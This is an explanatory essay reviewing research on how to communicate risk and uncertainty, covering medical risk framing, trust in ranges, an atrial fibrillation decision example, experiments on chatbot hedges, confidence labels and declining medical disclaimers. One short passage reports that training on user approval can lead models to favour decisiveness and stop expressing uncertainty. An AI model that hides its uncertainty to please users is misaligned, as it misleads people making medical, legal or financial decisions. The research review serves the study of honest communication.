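In 1995, letters to British doctors and press reports warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. As Büchter and colleagues recount, the absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about 14 extra women in every 100,000. The 100% was a relative risk, which compares one risk with another without showing the size of either, so a risk can double and still be tiny.

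A writer can also frame the same figure as a gain or a loss, by counting the people who escape a stroke or the people who have one. Ancker and colleagues conclude that this choice affects how people perceive a probability and how they feel about it, but they find much weaker evidence for effects on behaviour than for effects on perception. In two randomised trials with students and consumers, framing made no difference to how well people understood summaries of medical research (*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*). Both can be true because a reader can understand a number and still find it more alarming in one form than the other. Giving both counts avoids the choice and adds only a short clause.

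Pictures such as icon arrays help some readers. An icon array is a grid of, say, 100 small figures with the affected ones coloured in. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found icons easier to understand than written frequencies, and *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* lists several earlier studies in which pictures improved people's judgments. The grid has to show the unaffected people too, because Ancker and colleagues report that an array showing only the affected people changes how readers perceive the risk.

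Good design does not make up for low numeracy (difficulty working with numbers) or low health literacy. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared several well-designed ways of presenting the results of breast cancer treatment. The women understood all of them about equally well, but those with low health literacy had a poorer grasp of the survival rates whichever format they saw. In Webster's survey, the odds of having a higher expectation of a "very rare" side effect were nearly five times as high for people without academic qualifications as for graduates, although only 44 people without them took part. Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask these readers whether the numbers make sense and explain them another way.

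### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Experts often worry that people will stop believing them if they admit doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments. They distinguished trust in a number from trust in the people who produced it, two things that earlier discussions had often mixed.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read a vague caveat that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The averages below are on a seven-point scale.

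| | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without clearly reducing their trust in it. The vague caveat reduced trust in the number a good deal and trust in the source slightly.

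In later experiments, adding the word "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not register any uncertainty. A fourth experiment used immigration figures, on which the British public is divided. People hostile to immigration trusted the numbers less to begin with, but they reacted to the range and the caveat in the same way as everyone else. Pooling the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that the caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.15. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 with the caveat and by a negligible 0.03 with the range.

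The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about the labour market saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Compared with readers who saw 3.9% alone, those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. These readers already thought highly of the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a source that people distrust.

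In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, the caveat again lowered trust in the number, whether the number described current deaths or predicted future ones. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in the source in either study.

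An assistant's aim is appropriate reliance, so it shouldn't always give a range just because ranges seem harmless. A range that leaves trust unchanged may have gone unnoticed. In Kerr's British study, people who read that deaths might be anywhere from 371 to 1,081 a day rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only the central figure of 591. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, making a range four times as wide made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers had nothing to compare the range with. An assistant should therefore explain what each end of a range would mean for the decision, which a news story can't do for each reader.

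A vague caveat makes people doubt a number but gives them no idea how much to doubt it, so it probably lowers their reliance on good and bad figures alike.

Both teams studied uncertainty about a number that rests on decent evidence. Sometimes the evidence itself is poor, for example because the only studies were small or badly run. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, describe this kind of uncertainty as especially challenging to communicate. A range does not express it, because the range may be wrong too. A plain statement that the evidence is weak sets no bounds on the error, so readers may react to it more as they do to the vague caveat. If they do, some loss of trust is warranted, and the assistant should not leave the statement out to avoid it.

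Average effects also hide people who react badly. In older studies of environmental risks, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence (*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 2019). None of these experiments used a chatbot as the source, so their findings on trust in the source are the least safe to apply to AI assistants.

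### The figures for the man with atrial fibrillation

Doctors estimate the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation with a points system called CHA2DS2-VASc. Suppose the 68-year-old man has high blood pressure that is controlled by tablets and no other condition that adds points. He scores 2, one point for his age and one for his blood pressure. On HAS-BLED, a similar system for bleeding, he also scores 2, one point for his age and one for his ibuprofen.

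An English health service leaflet, Vale of York CCG's *Patient / Healthcare Professional Decision Aid* (2016), gives counts for each score. The counts come from a decision aid by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service.

| Of 1,000 people with his scores, in one year | No blood thinner | Blood thinner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
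| Have a stroke | 25 | 8 | 17 fewer |
| Do not have a stroke | 975 | 992 | |
| Have a major bleed | 7 | 19 | 12 more |
| Do not have a major bleed | 993 | 981 | |

An assistant could use these figures to push him either way without writing anything false. It could tell him that the drug "cuts your risk of stroke by 68%, and major bleeding is unlikely", or that it "nearly triples your risk of a major bleed, and only raises your chance of avoiding a stroke from 97.5% to 99.2%". Each version gives a relative risk for one outcome and something that sounds small for the other. The assistant could also mislead him by using the European labels, under which major bleeding at 19 in 1,000 is "common", a word he might well take to mean one patient in three.

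A better answer uses the same group, the same year and the same kind of count throughout:

> "Of 1,000 people with your scores, about 25 have a stroke in a year if they take no blood thinner, and 975 do not. If they all take one, about 8 have a stroke and 992 do not. About 7 have a major bleed without the drug, and about 19 with it. So treating 1,000 people for a year prevents about 17 strokes and causes about 12 major bleeds. Nobody can tell in advance which people will be helped or harmed."

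A stroke and a bleed are different harms, so he can't decide just by comparing the 17 with the 12. Strokes can leave people permanently disabled, and some bleeds are fatal. He may also be able to lower his bleeding risk by giving up ibuprofen, which would reduce his bleeding score from 2 to 1. The leaflet gives 19 major bleeds per 1,000 people on treatment with a score of 2, and 7 per 1,000 with a score of 1. His own risk might not fall by that much, since people with different scores differ in other ways, but the possible reduction is a good reason to ask his pharmacist about another painkiller. NICE's *Atrial fibrillation* (2021), the current guideline, lists drugs such as ibuprofen among the bleeding risks that doctors should help patients reduce.

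The figures are less certain than they look in the table. *Evaluating the Benefits and Harms of Anticoagulation in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Ebell, 2018) discusses a 69-year-old man with the same stroke score. One large study put the untreated risk at 25 in 1,000 a year, but a pooled analysis of four others put it at 15. Blood thinners prevent about 60% of strokes, so at the lower rate they would prevent only 9 in 1,000, fewer than the 12 extra bleeds. In a study of 33,434 patients, the net benefit of treatment also varied with the published stroke rate that the researchers used (HealthDay's *Net benefit of anticoagulants for A-fib varies with stroke rate*, 2018).

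Sources also disagree about how much bleeding to attribute to the drug. For a patient with a bleeding score of 3, Ebell and the leaflet both give 24 major bleeds a year per 1,000 treated patients. Ebell attributes all 24 to the drug, while the leaflet attributes 15 to it and assumes that the other 9 would have happened anyway. The leaflet's approach is more sensible, but the 9 is hard to estimate because few studies have directly compared bleeding in treated and untreated patients, as Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Atrial fibrillation* notes in its review of one decision aid. Two American decision aids differ by more. Healthwise's *AFIB Patient View* gives 4 extra serious bleeds per 100 people treated over five years, while Mayo Clinic's *Anticoagulation Choice* gives 9 extra bleeds that need emergency treatment over the same period.

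An assistant can put most of this into one range and explain why it matters: "Studies disagree, so a blood thinner could prevent from about 9 to 17 strokes in 1,000 people. At the low end, the benefit and the risk of bleeding are close, and your priorities matter more." It should add that NICE still recommends offering a blood thinner to people with his score, and advises doctors that the benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding for most people.

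Medicine has tables like this one because researchers have followed many thousands of patients. There is usually no such table for disputes between tenants and landlords, so an assistant that told a tenant the chances of winning were "about 70 in 100" would probably be making the number up. It would do better to name the facts that the outcome depends on.

### Saying that the figure may be wrong for him

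The range from 9 to 17 reflects only the disagreement among studies. The assistant may also have used the wrong row of the table, which could cause a larger error. If the man does not have high blood pressure, his score is 1, and the drug would prevent about 4 strokes in 1,000. If he has diabetes as well as high blood pressure, his score is 3, and the drug would prevent about 25.

The man can resolve this uncertainty himself, unlike uncertainty from chance or gaps in the science, so the assistant should state it separately. If the assistant combined it with the risk, as in "I am 90% sure that your risk is 2.5%", he could confuse the two percentages.

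Healthwise's decision aid offers a model. If a user answers "I'm not sure" to some of the questions about medical history, it shows the risk as usual but puts a separate notice above it, warning that the estimate may be low because a question was unanswered. The notice can give the direction of the error because an undiagnosed condition can only add points to the score.

An assistant could follow the same pattern straight after the figures:

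> "These numbers apply only if your CHA2DS2-VASc score is 2. I worked out that score from your age and blood pressure, without seeing your records. If you also have diabetes, heart failure or artery disease, or have had a stroke, your risk of stroke is higher than these numbers show. Your doctor or pharmacist can tell you what your score is."

This also gives him some protection if the assistant has misremembered the table or learned an old one. NICE replaced the guideline behind the leaflet in 2021 and now prefers a different bleeding score, ORBIT, because ORBIT predicts bleeding more accurately. The man can't be expected to know that, but he can ask for his two scores and what they mean for him, and a pharmacist who hears the assistant's figures can tell him if they are out of date.

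## Hedging within an answer and how users respond

A hedge, unlike a disclaimer, shows the user which claim to check. How much hedges help depends on whether they fall mostly on wrong claims and whether users act on them. Most of the experiments test whether users act on hedges, and users often don't.

### What a well-placed hedge is worth

Suppose an assistant gives a woman 100 answers about medicines, and 20 of them are wrong. She follows every answer that has no hedge and checks every hedged answer with a pharmacist, who corrects any errors.

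| Hedged answers | Questions for the pharmacist | Errors she follows | Times she ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 30, of which 15 are wrong | 30 | 5 | 95 |
| 30, chosen at random | 30 | 14 | 86 |
| All 100, and she asks every time | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All 100, and she ignores the hedges | 0 | 20 | 80 |

When the hedges are well placed, the user catches an error in half of her questions to the pharmacist. When they are placed at random, she catches one in only a fifth, and the rise from 80 to 86 correct answers comes entirely from consulting a professional 30 times. If every answer is hedged, she can't use the hedges to decide which ones to check.

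The well-placed hedges in this example have a discrimination score of about 0.78, near the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions. The assumption that the woman can ask a pharmacist is less realistic. If she had nobody to ask and dropped every hedged answer, she would avoid 15 errors and lose 15 good answers with well-placed hedges, compared with 6 errors avoided and 24 good answers lost with random ones.

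### Why readers need the signal

The GPT-3 experiment showed that lay readers are poor at telling accurate answers from low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues also asked those readers what they would do next. On a five-point scale, their willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.00 for accurate answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy ones. Their wish to look for more information averaged 3.65 for accurate answers and 3.88 for low-accuracy ones. Both differences could be due to chance.

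Hedges in the text do not always help. One patient in that experiment asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader would probably take this for the ordinary uncertainty of any operation and not realize that it might be the wrong operation.

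Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can tell from an LLM's prose whether its answer is right. They showed 122 people an LLM's answers to exam or trivia questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, with discrimination scores of about 0.6. The LLMs' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained usable information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

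Longer explanations made readers more confident in answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. They trusted the answers with long explanations most, but their discrimination score, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for those and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. A long explanation may therefore weaken a hedge at the start of a reply, even if it adds no evidence about whether the answer is right.

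### "I'm not sure, but..."

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot so that four were right and four were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw no hedges, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

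First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% correct) that could be due to chance. People without AI did best, with 74.2% correct, but the AI that the others used was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI had answered correctly from the others.

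| Participants' correct answers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

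With a first-person hedge, users did 8.4 percentage points better when the AI was wrong and 3.0 points worse when it was right. With an impersonal hedge, they did 15.2 points better when the AI was wrong but 11.7 points worse when it was right, so the impersonal hedge caused much more underreliance.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because it usually helps to doubt a source that is wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about 2 points, and impersonal ones by about 9. The experiment therefore supports hedging answers that are quite likely to be wrong, but not hedging a good assistant's answers indiscriminately.

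Even with a first-person hedge, participants got only 52.0% of the questions right when the AI was wrong. Most did not do what the woman in the 100-answer example does. They reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of those without one. The hedges did not say what was doubtful or where to check it. "Ask your pharmacist to check this dose against your last kidney test" tells a patient what to check and whom to ask, but Kim and colleagues did not test such hedges.

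The two wordings also led people to explain the AI's uncertainty differently. In the impersonal group, 51.5% thought the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was hard, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group. People in the first-person group were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% compared with 7.4%). An assistant should therefore keep "it's not clear" for gaps in the science and use "I'm not sure" when it may have the facts wrong.

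When giving urgent advice, the assistant also has to separate doubt about the diagnosis from doubt about the action. "I can't tell whether this is a stroke, so call an ambulance now" hedges only the diagnosis, while "You may want to consider calling an ambulance" weakens the instruction that could save the user's life.

### Stronger reactions to other hedges

Some experiments have found much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used trivia questions, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". By contrast, Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 73.4% of answers that had a first-person hedge. A full explanation with links followed their hedges, which probably restored some confidence. Agreement also overstates reliance, since people who never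 saw the AI's answers gave the same answers 58.4% of the time.

Wording that suits one language may not suit another. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty in Japanese were weak, while 96% of those in English were moderate or strong. Users are probably less likely to notice a hedge in a language where most answers have one.

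*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a puzzle task. 210 people read messages from a worker placing pieces and judged its latest move. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the messages were generic, 57.1% when they described the move in more detail, and 36.4% when they were hedged. Hedges also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. When the model's measured uncertainty triggered the hedges, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves but did not show the same improvement in telling right moves from wrong ones. Only 42 people saw that version, but it is the closest to what a real assistant could do.

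People who could see the puzzle board accepted the fewest wrong moves (30.1%). An assistant can sometimes show users the evidence in a similar way. For example, it can quote the sentence in a tenancy agreement that its answer depends on, so the tenant can check the answer against it.

### When better judgement does not improve decisions

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, the LLM's answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of its internal confidence. To estimate the effect of well-matched hedges, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not get more of the exam questions right.

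The researchers had told participants to use only the LLM's response and their own knowledge, and the questions were too hard for most of them. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants could learn from a hedge that the LLM's answer was doubtful, but not which of the other three options was correct.

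Two features of Kim and colleagues' study help explain why it found better decisions and Steyvers and colleagues' study did not. Kim's participants could search the web, and their questions had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer gave them the right one. Decisions about medicines usually have more than two options, so a user who doubts a suggested dose still needs someone to tell her the right one.

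### Marking words, claims or whole answers

A single medical answer can contain a well-known fact and a doubtful one, so marking the uncertainty of each part separately seems sensible. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of marking uncertainty with no marking. They gave 192 people eight medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty, which the researchers call relation-level marking. A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

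| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each claim | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

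None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. Shading the words made participants agree with the AI more, with no detectable difference between when it was right and when it was wrong. One reason may be that the shading came from token probabilities, which can reflect only a choice of wording. Some participants used the shading to decide where to look more closely, but participants had mixed opinions of it.

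The diagram left people less sure of their own answers, yet they checked less. One participant verified nothing because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Reading the diagram may have satisfied people's wish to investigate, but it was not an independent check, because the AI had also written the arguments and estimated their uncertainty.

The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in the results. The participants had degrees and experience with LLMs, and people with less education might find a diagram of arguments harder to use.

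### Highlighting doubtful content or removing it

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked whether users should see doubtful content. They showed 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average, and asked them to judge whether statements about each person were correct. Participants saw either the original text or a version with the wrong parts highlighted, removed, or replaced by something vaguer, such as "another country in the 1950s" for "Paris in 1950".

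People judged 90% of statements correctly with the vaguer text, 86% with the wrong parts removed, 78% with the original and 66% with highlights. Accuracy with highlights was clearly lower than with the vaguer or shortened text, but not clearly lower than with the original. People also trusted the system more when it hid the wrong parts (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.2 for the original and highlighted versions).

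Human annotators had identified the errors, so the displays made no mistakes about which facts to hide or highlight. An assistant has to rely on its own estimates, which miss some errors and flag some true statements. If it removes a true warning about bleeding by mistake, the user can't see that anything is missing, whereas highlighting would leave the warning on the page. Such removals would add to the omissions that already make up most severe errors in medical answers.

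Being less specific is often a good alternative to hedging, as long as the statement is still useful. An assistant unsure whether a court allows 14 or 21 days for an appeal could tell the user that the deadline may be only two weeks away and that the court's letter should give the date. Saying only that there is a deadline would also be true, but the user might not realize that they need to check the letter right away.

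### Confidence labels

Companies can also put a confidence label beside the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about such labels and found that they disagreed on what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

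Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Some screenshots also showed the chatbot's confidence, which was high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

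On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the labels affected ratings as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. The labels could not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones because they were unrelated to accuracy.

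The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, with the largest drop after a confident error. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may therefore be preferable. Caution makes sense for an individual label when the evidence is borderline. As a general policy, it would bring the assistant closer to hedging everything, and users could no longer use the labels to decide what to check.

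The people in this experiment only rated screenshots and made no decisions. Outside an experiment, usually nobody reveals the right answer either. Someone who faints after taking too much labetalol may never connect the fainting to the dose.

### How often users question answers in real conversations

Experiments ask people to evaluate answers, which may make them unusually careful. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The other replies continued the conversation without visible doubt.

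Uncertain wording made little difference to how users responded. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support rather than carry on, and about 4% more likely to dispute the answer rather than carry on. Hedging may not have caused even these small differences, because assistants may hedge more on questions where users would have doubted the answer anyway. In technical help, uncertain wording was linked more to requests for support than to disputes. Users can often try a technical fix and report back, but nobody should test a dose of medicine that way.

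The logs leave out people who read an answer and closed the window, and they don't show whether anyone called a pharmacist. The 28.7% checking rate also includes asking the assistant "Are you sure?", although the reply comes from the same source as the possible error. The true rate of independent checking could therefore be higher or lower.

Two other findings may help explain the weak response. About 62% of replies from Grok, xAI's assistant, contained uncertain wording, which is too often for users to stop each time. In the main analysis, 31.9% of answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Some platforms may have shown sources that the records did not preserve. Still, users who want to act on a hedge often have to find the evidence themselves.

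### Whether hedges make an assistant more persuasive

An assistant that admits doubt may seem modest and honest, which may lead users to believe it more. Kim and colleagues took this possibility seriously because research in marketing had found first-person hedges more persuasive than impersonal ones. A few of their participants suspected that the AI hedged "to appear more human" or to protect its credibility.

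Their main results do not support the worry. First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the AI, did not make it seem more human, and barely changed beliefs about its competence and honesty. But milder hedges may work differently. In a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, people played the word game Codenames with an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the AI was accurate. If moderate hedging raises trust even in an inaccurate assistant, a company could use it as a sales technique. However, little is at stake in a word game, and better performance does benefit the player.

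Hedging some answers can also make the unhedged ones seem safer. This helps when the hedges are well placed, because the woman in the 100-answer example gains by following unhedged answers without checking, though she still follows five errors. If an assistant never hedges when it lacks a fact about the user, its unhedged answers will most mislead people with unusual conditions. Kim and colleagues found little sign in a single session that hedges made unhedged errors more misleading. On those errors, people in the impersonal group were correct about as often as people who saw no hedges (32.8% and 33.0%). Months of use might have a different effect.

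Developers should therefore judge a hedge by whether it helps users rely on the assistant's answers when they are right and not when they are wrong. Neither a rise in trust nor a fall in agreement is enough to show this.

### Whether users prefer a confident assistant

A company whose assistant hedges may lose customers. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use Kim and colleagues' AI again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), even though they made better decisions with it. One participant found the AI too "non-committal" to trust. Developers who train an assistant on users' approval could therefore teach it not to express uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models tended to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

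People's stated wishes differ from how they respond to hedging. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health. The figures were 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, but only 59% for everyday questions. These are among the few results on hedging that cover law and money, but they measure only what people say they want.

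Both findings can be true, because someone may generally want to know when an AI is unsure and still be annoyed by one that expresses doubt at random in half its answers, as Kim and colleagues' did. Rarer and more accurate hedges might annoy people less, although that experiment did not test them. People probably differ too, and *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) predicts that those with a strong need for a firm answer will prefer an assistant that hides its uncertainty.

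An assistant could respect that preference in most conversations by leaving out minor hedges and keeping its answers short. It should still state any doubt that could change a serious decision, because a user who asked for less hedging about recipes and holiday plans has not agreed to go without a warning about a drug dose.

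## Disclaimers, risk notices and the laws that require them

A disclaimer, unlike a hedge, is the same for every answer. "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" appears under a correct dose of a blood thinner and under a dose ten times too high, so its discrimination score is 0.5. At most, it can make people more careful in general. A risk notice is longer, describes specific ways an assistant fails, and usually appears before the person starts using it. It doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either, but it can cover the subject the user is asking about.

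### From warning to decision

A warning protects users only if they notice it, understand it, believe it applies to them and act differently as a result. Some users drop out at each step. Suppose 60% of users notice a line of text, 80% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to their question, and a third of those check the answer. The warning then leads to a check in 8% of cases (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.33). These figures are invented, but they show how a warning in plain view can change very little.

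People are less likely to read a disclaimer they see repeatedly. Suppose a woman asks an assistant 100 questions and it gets 95 right. Every answer carries the same disclaimer, and in 95 cases she loses nothing by ignoring it. She may never find out about the five wrong answers, so she learns to stop reading the disclaimer. This is usually called alarm fatigue.

A user can also read the line without seeing how it applies to them. "Mistakes" suggests wrong facts, so the man with atrial fibrillation may not think of his missing kidney results. He may also think the warning is meant for other people, particularly if the assistant has served him well so far.

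A user can act on a disclaimer only if he knows what to do. Researchers who study fear-based messages distinguish the threat in a message from the reader's ability to respond to it. Zhou and colleagues, in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite an analysis of 127 papers in which such messages worked better when they also helped people see how to respond. "Check important info" leaves the user to work out which information is important and where to check it.

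*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI to get something done. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI in the end, but few measured whether they became suspicious or tried to check its output, so when a warning fails, researchers seldom know which step failed. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, though few researchers have tested them.

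### Whom the warning protects

A company posts a disclaimer partly so that it can later say it warned the person who came to harm. A broad statement covering every possible error serves that purpose, even if few people read it. A user needs a specific warning when making a decision, along with an action to take. OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, as a spokesperson pointed out in the bromide case, but that exclusion suits the company's purpose much better than the user's.

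Disclaimers may protect companies less than they hope. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. It held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. But *Moffatt* concerned an airline's rules for its own fares, so it does not settle what the maker of a general-purpose assistant owes to someone who asks about a drug.

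Advertising can also undo the effect of a disclaimer. A company that promotes its chatbot as an expert encourages people to assume its answers have been checked, and people who believe that have little reason to take the small print seriously. The US Federal Trade Commission penalised DoNotPay $193,000 for claiming without evidence in its marketing that a chatbot was the equivalent of a human lawyer.

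The placement of a warning can show whom it serves. Gregory's February 2026 Guardian report, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, looked at the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Google showed no disclaimer when people first saw medical advice. According to the longer version in the Irish Examiner, they saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end of the extra text, where it appeared in a smaller, lighter font. In it, Google told them to consult a professional for medical advice and added that "AI responses may include mistakes".

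Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson called the disclaimer clear and said that the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention when appropriate. But people who act on the first few lines without reading further never see the disclaimer, and they need it more than those who read to the end.

### How often disclaimers appear

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted disclaimers in answers to 500 medical questions based on common web searches. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onwards each question three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot replace one, so advice to see a doctor did not qualify.

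The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The decline is real but less smooth than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average because it put disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, did so in 2.5%.

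Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through the connection that software developers use, so their count leaves out the standing disclaimer that the ChatGPT website still showed under the chat window in 2025. Their finding that disclaimers nearly vanished applies only to the text of the answers.

Disclaimers disappeared unevenly across topics. Across all years, models put them in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicines. A wrong answer about an emergency or a medicine can do harm within hours. However, models were more likely to add disclaimers when medical images showed worrying findings than when they showed harmless ones.

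Other researchers have counted different things. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models and used another LLM to check for any AI or medical disclaimer. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* covers three older models that interpreted hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) covers Google's answers about baby care and pregnancy, and its count includes advice to see a professional.

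| | Kind of answer | Share with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Medical questions, models from 2025 | 0.97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health questions, 41 models | 11% |
| *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* | Google's AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy | 10.6%, including advice to see a professional |
| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* | Children's hip X-rays, three older models | 60.0% to 96.9%, depending on the model |

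The 11% does not show that disclaimers have returned since 2025, because mental health was already one of the subjects where most of them appeared, and the newer definition may be broader. A more informative 2026 figure from the same researchers is that 85% of the answers advised seeing a professional. Models may have largely replaced "I am not a doctor" with "see a doctor", which at least tells the user what to do.

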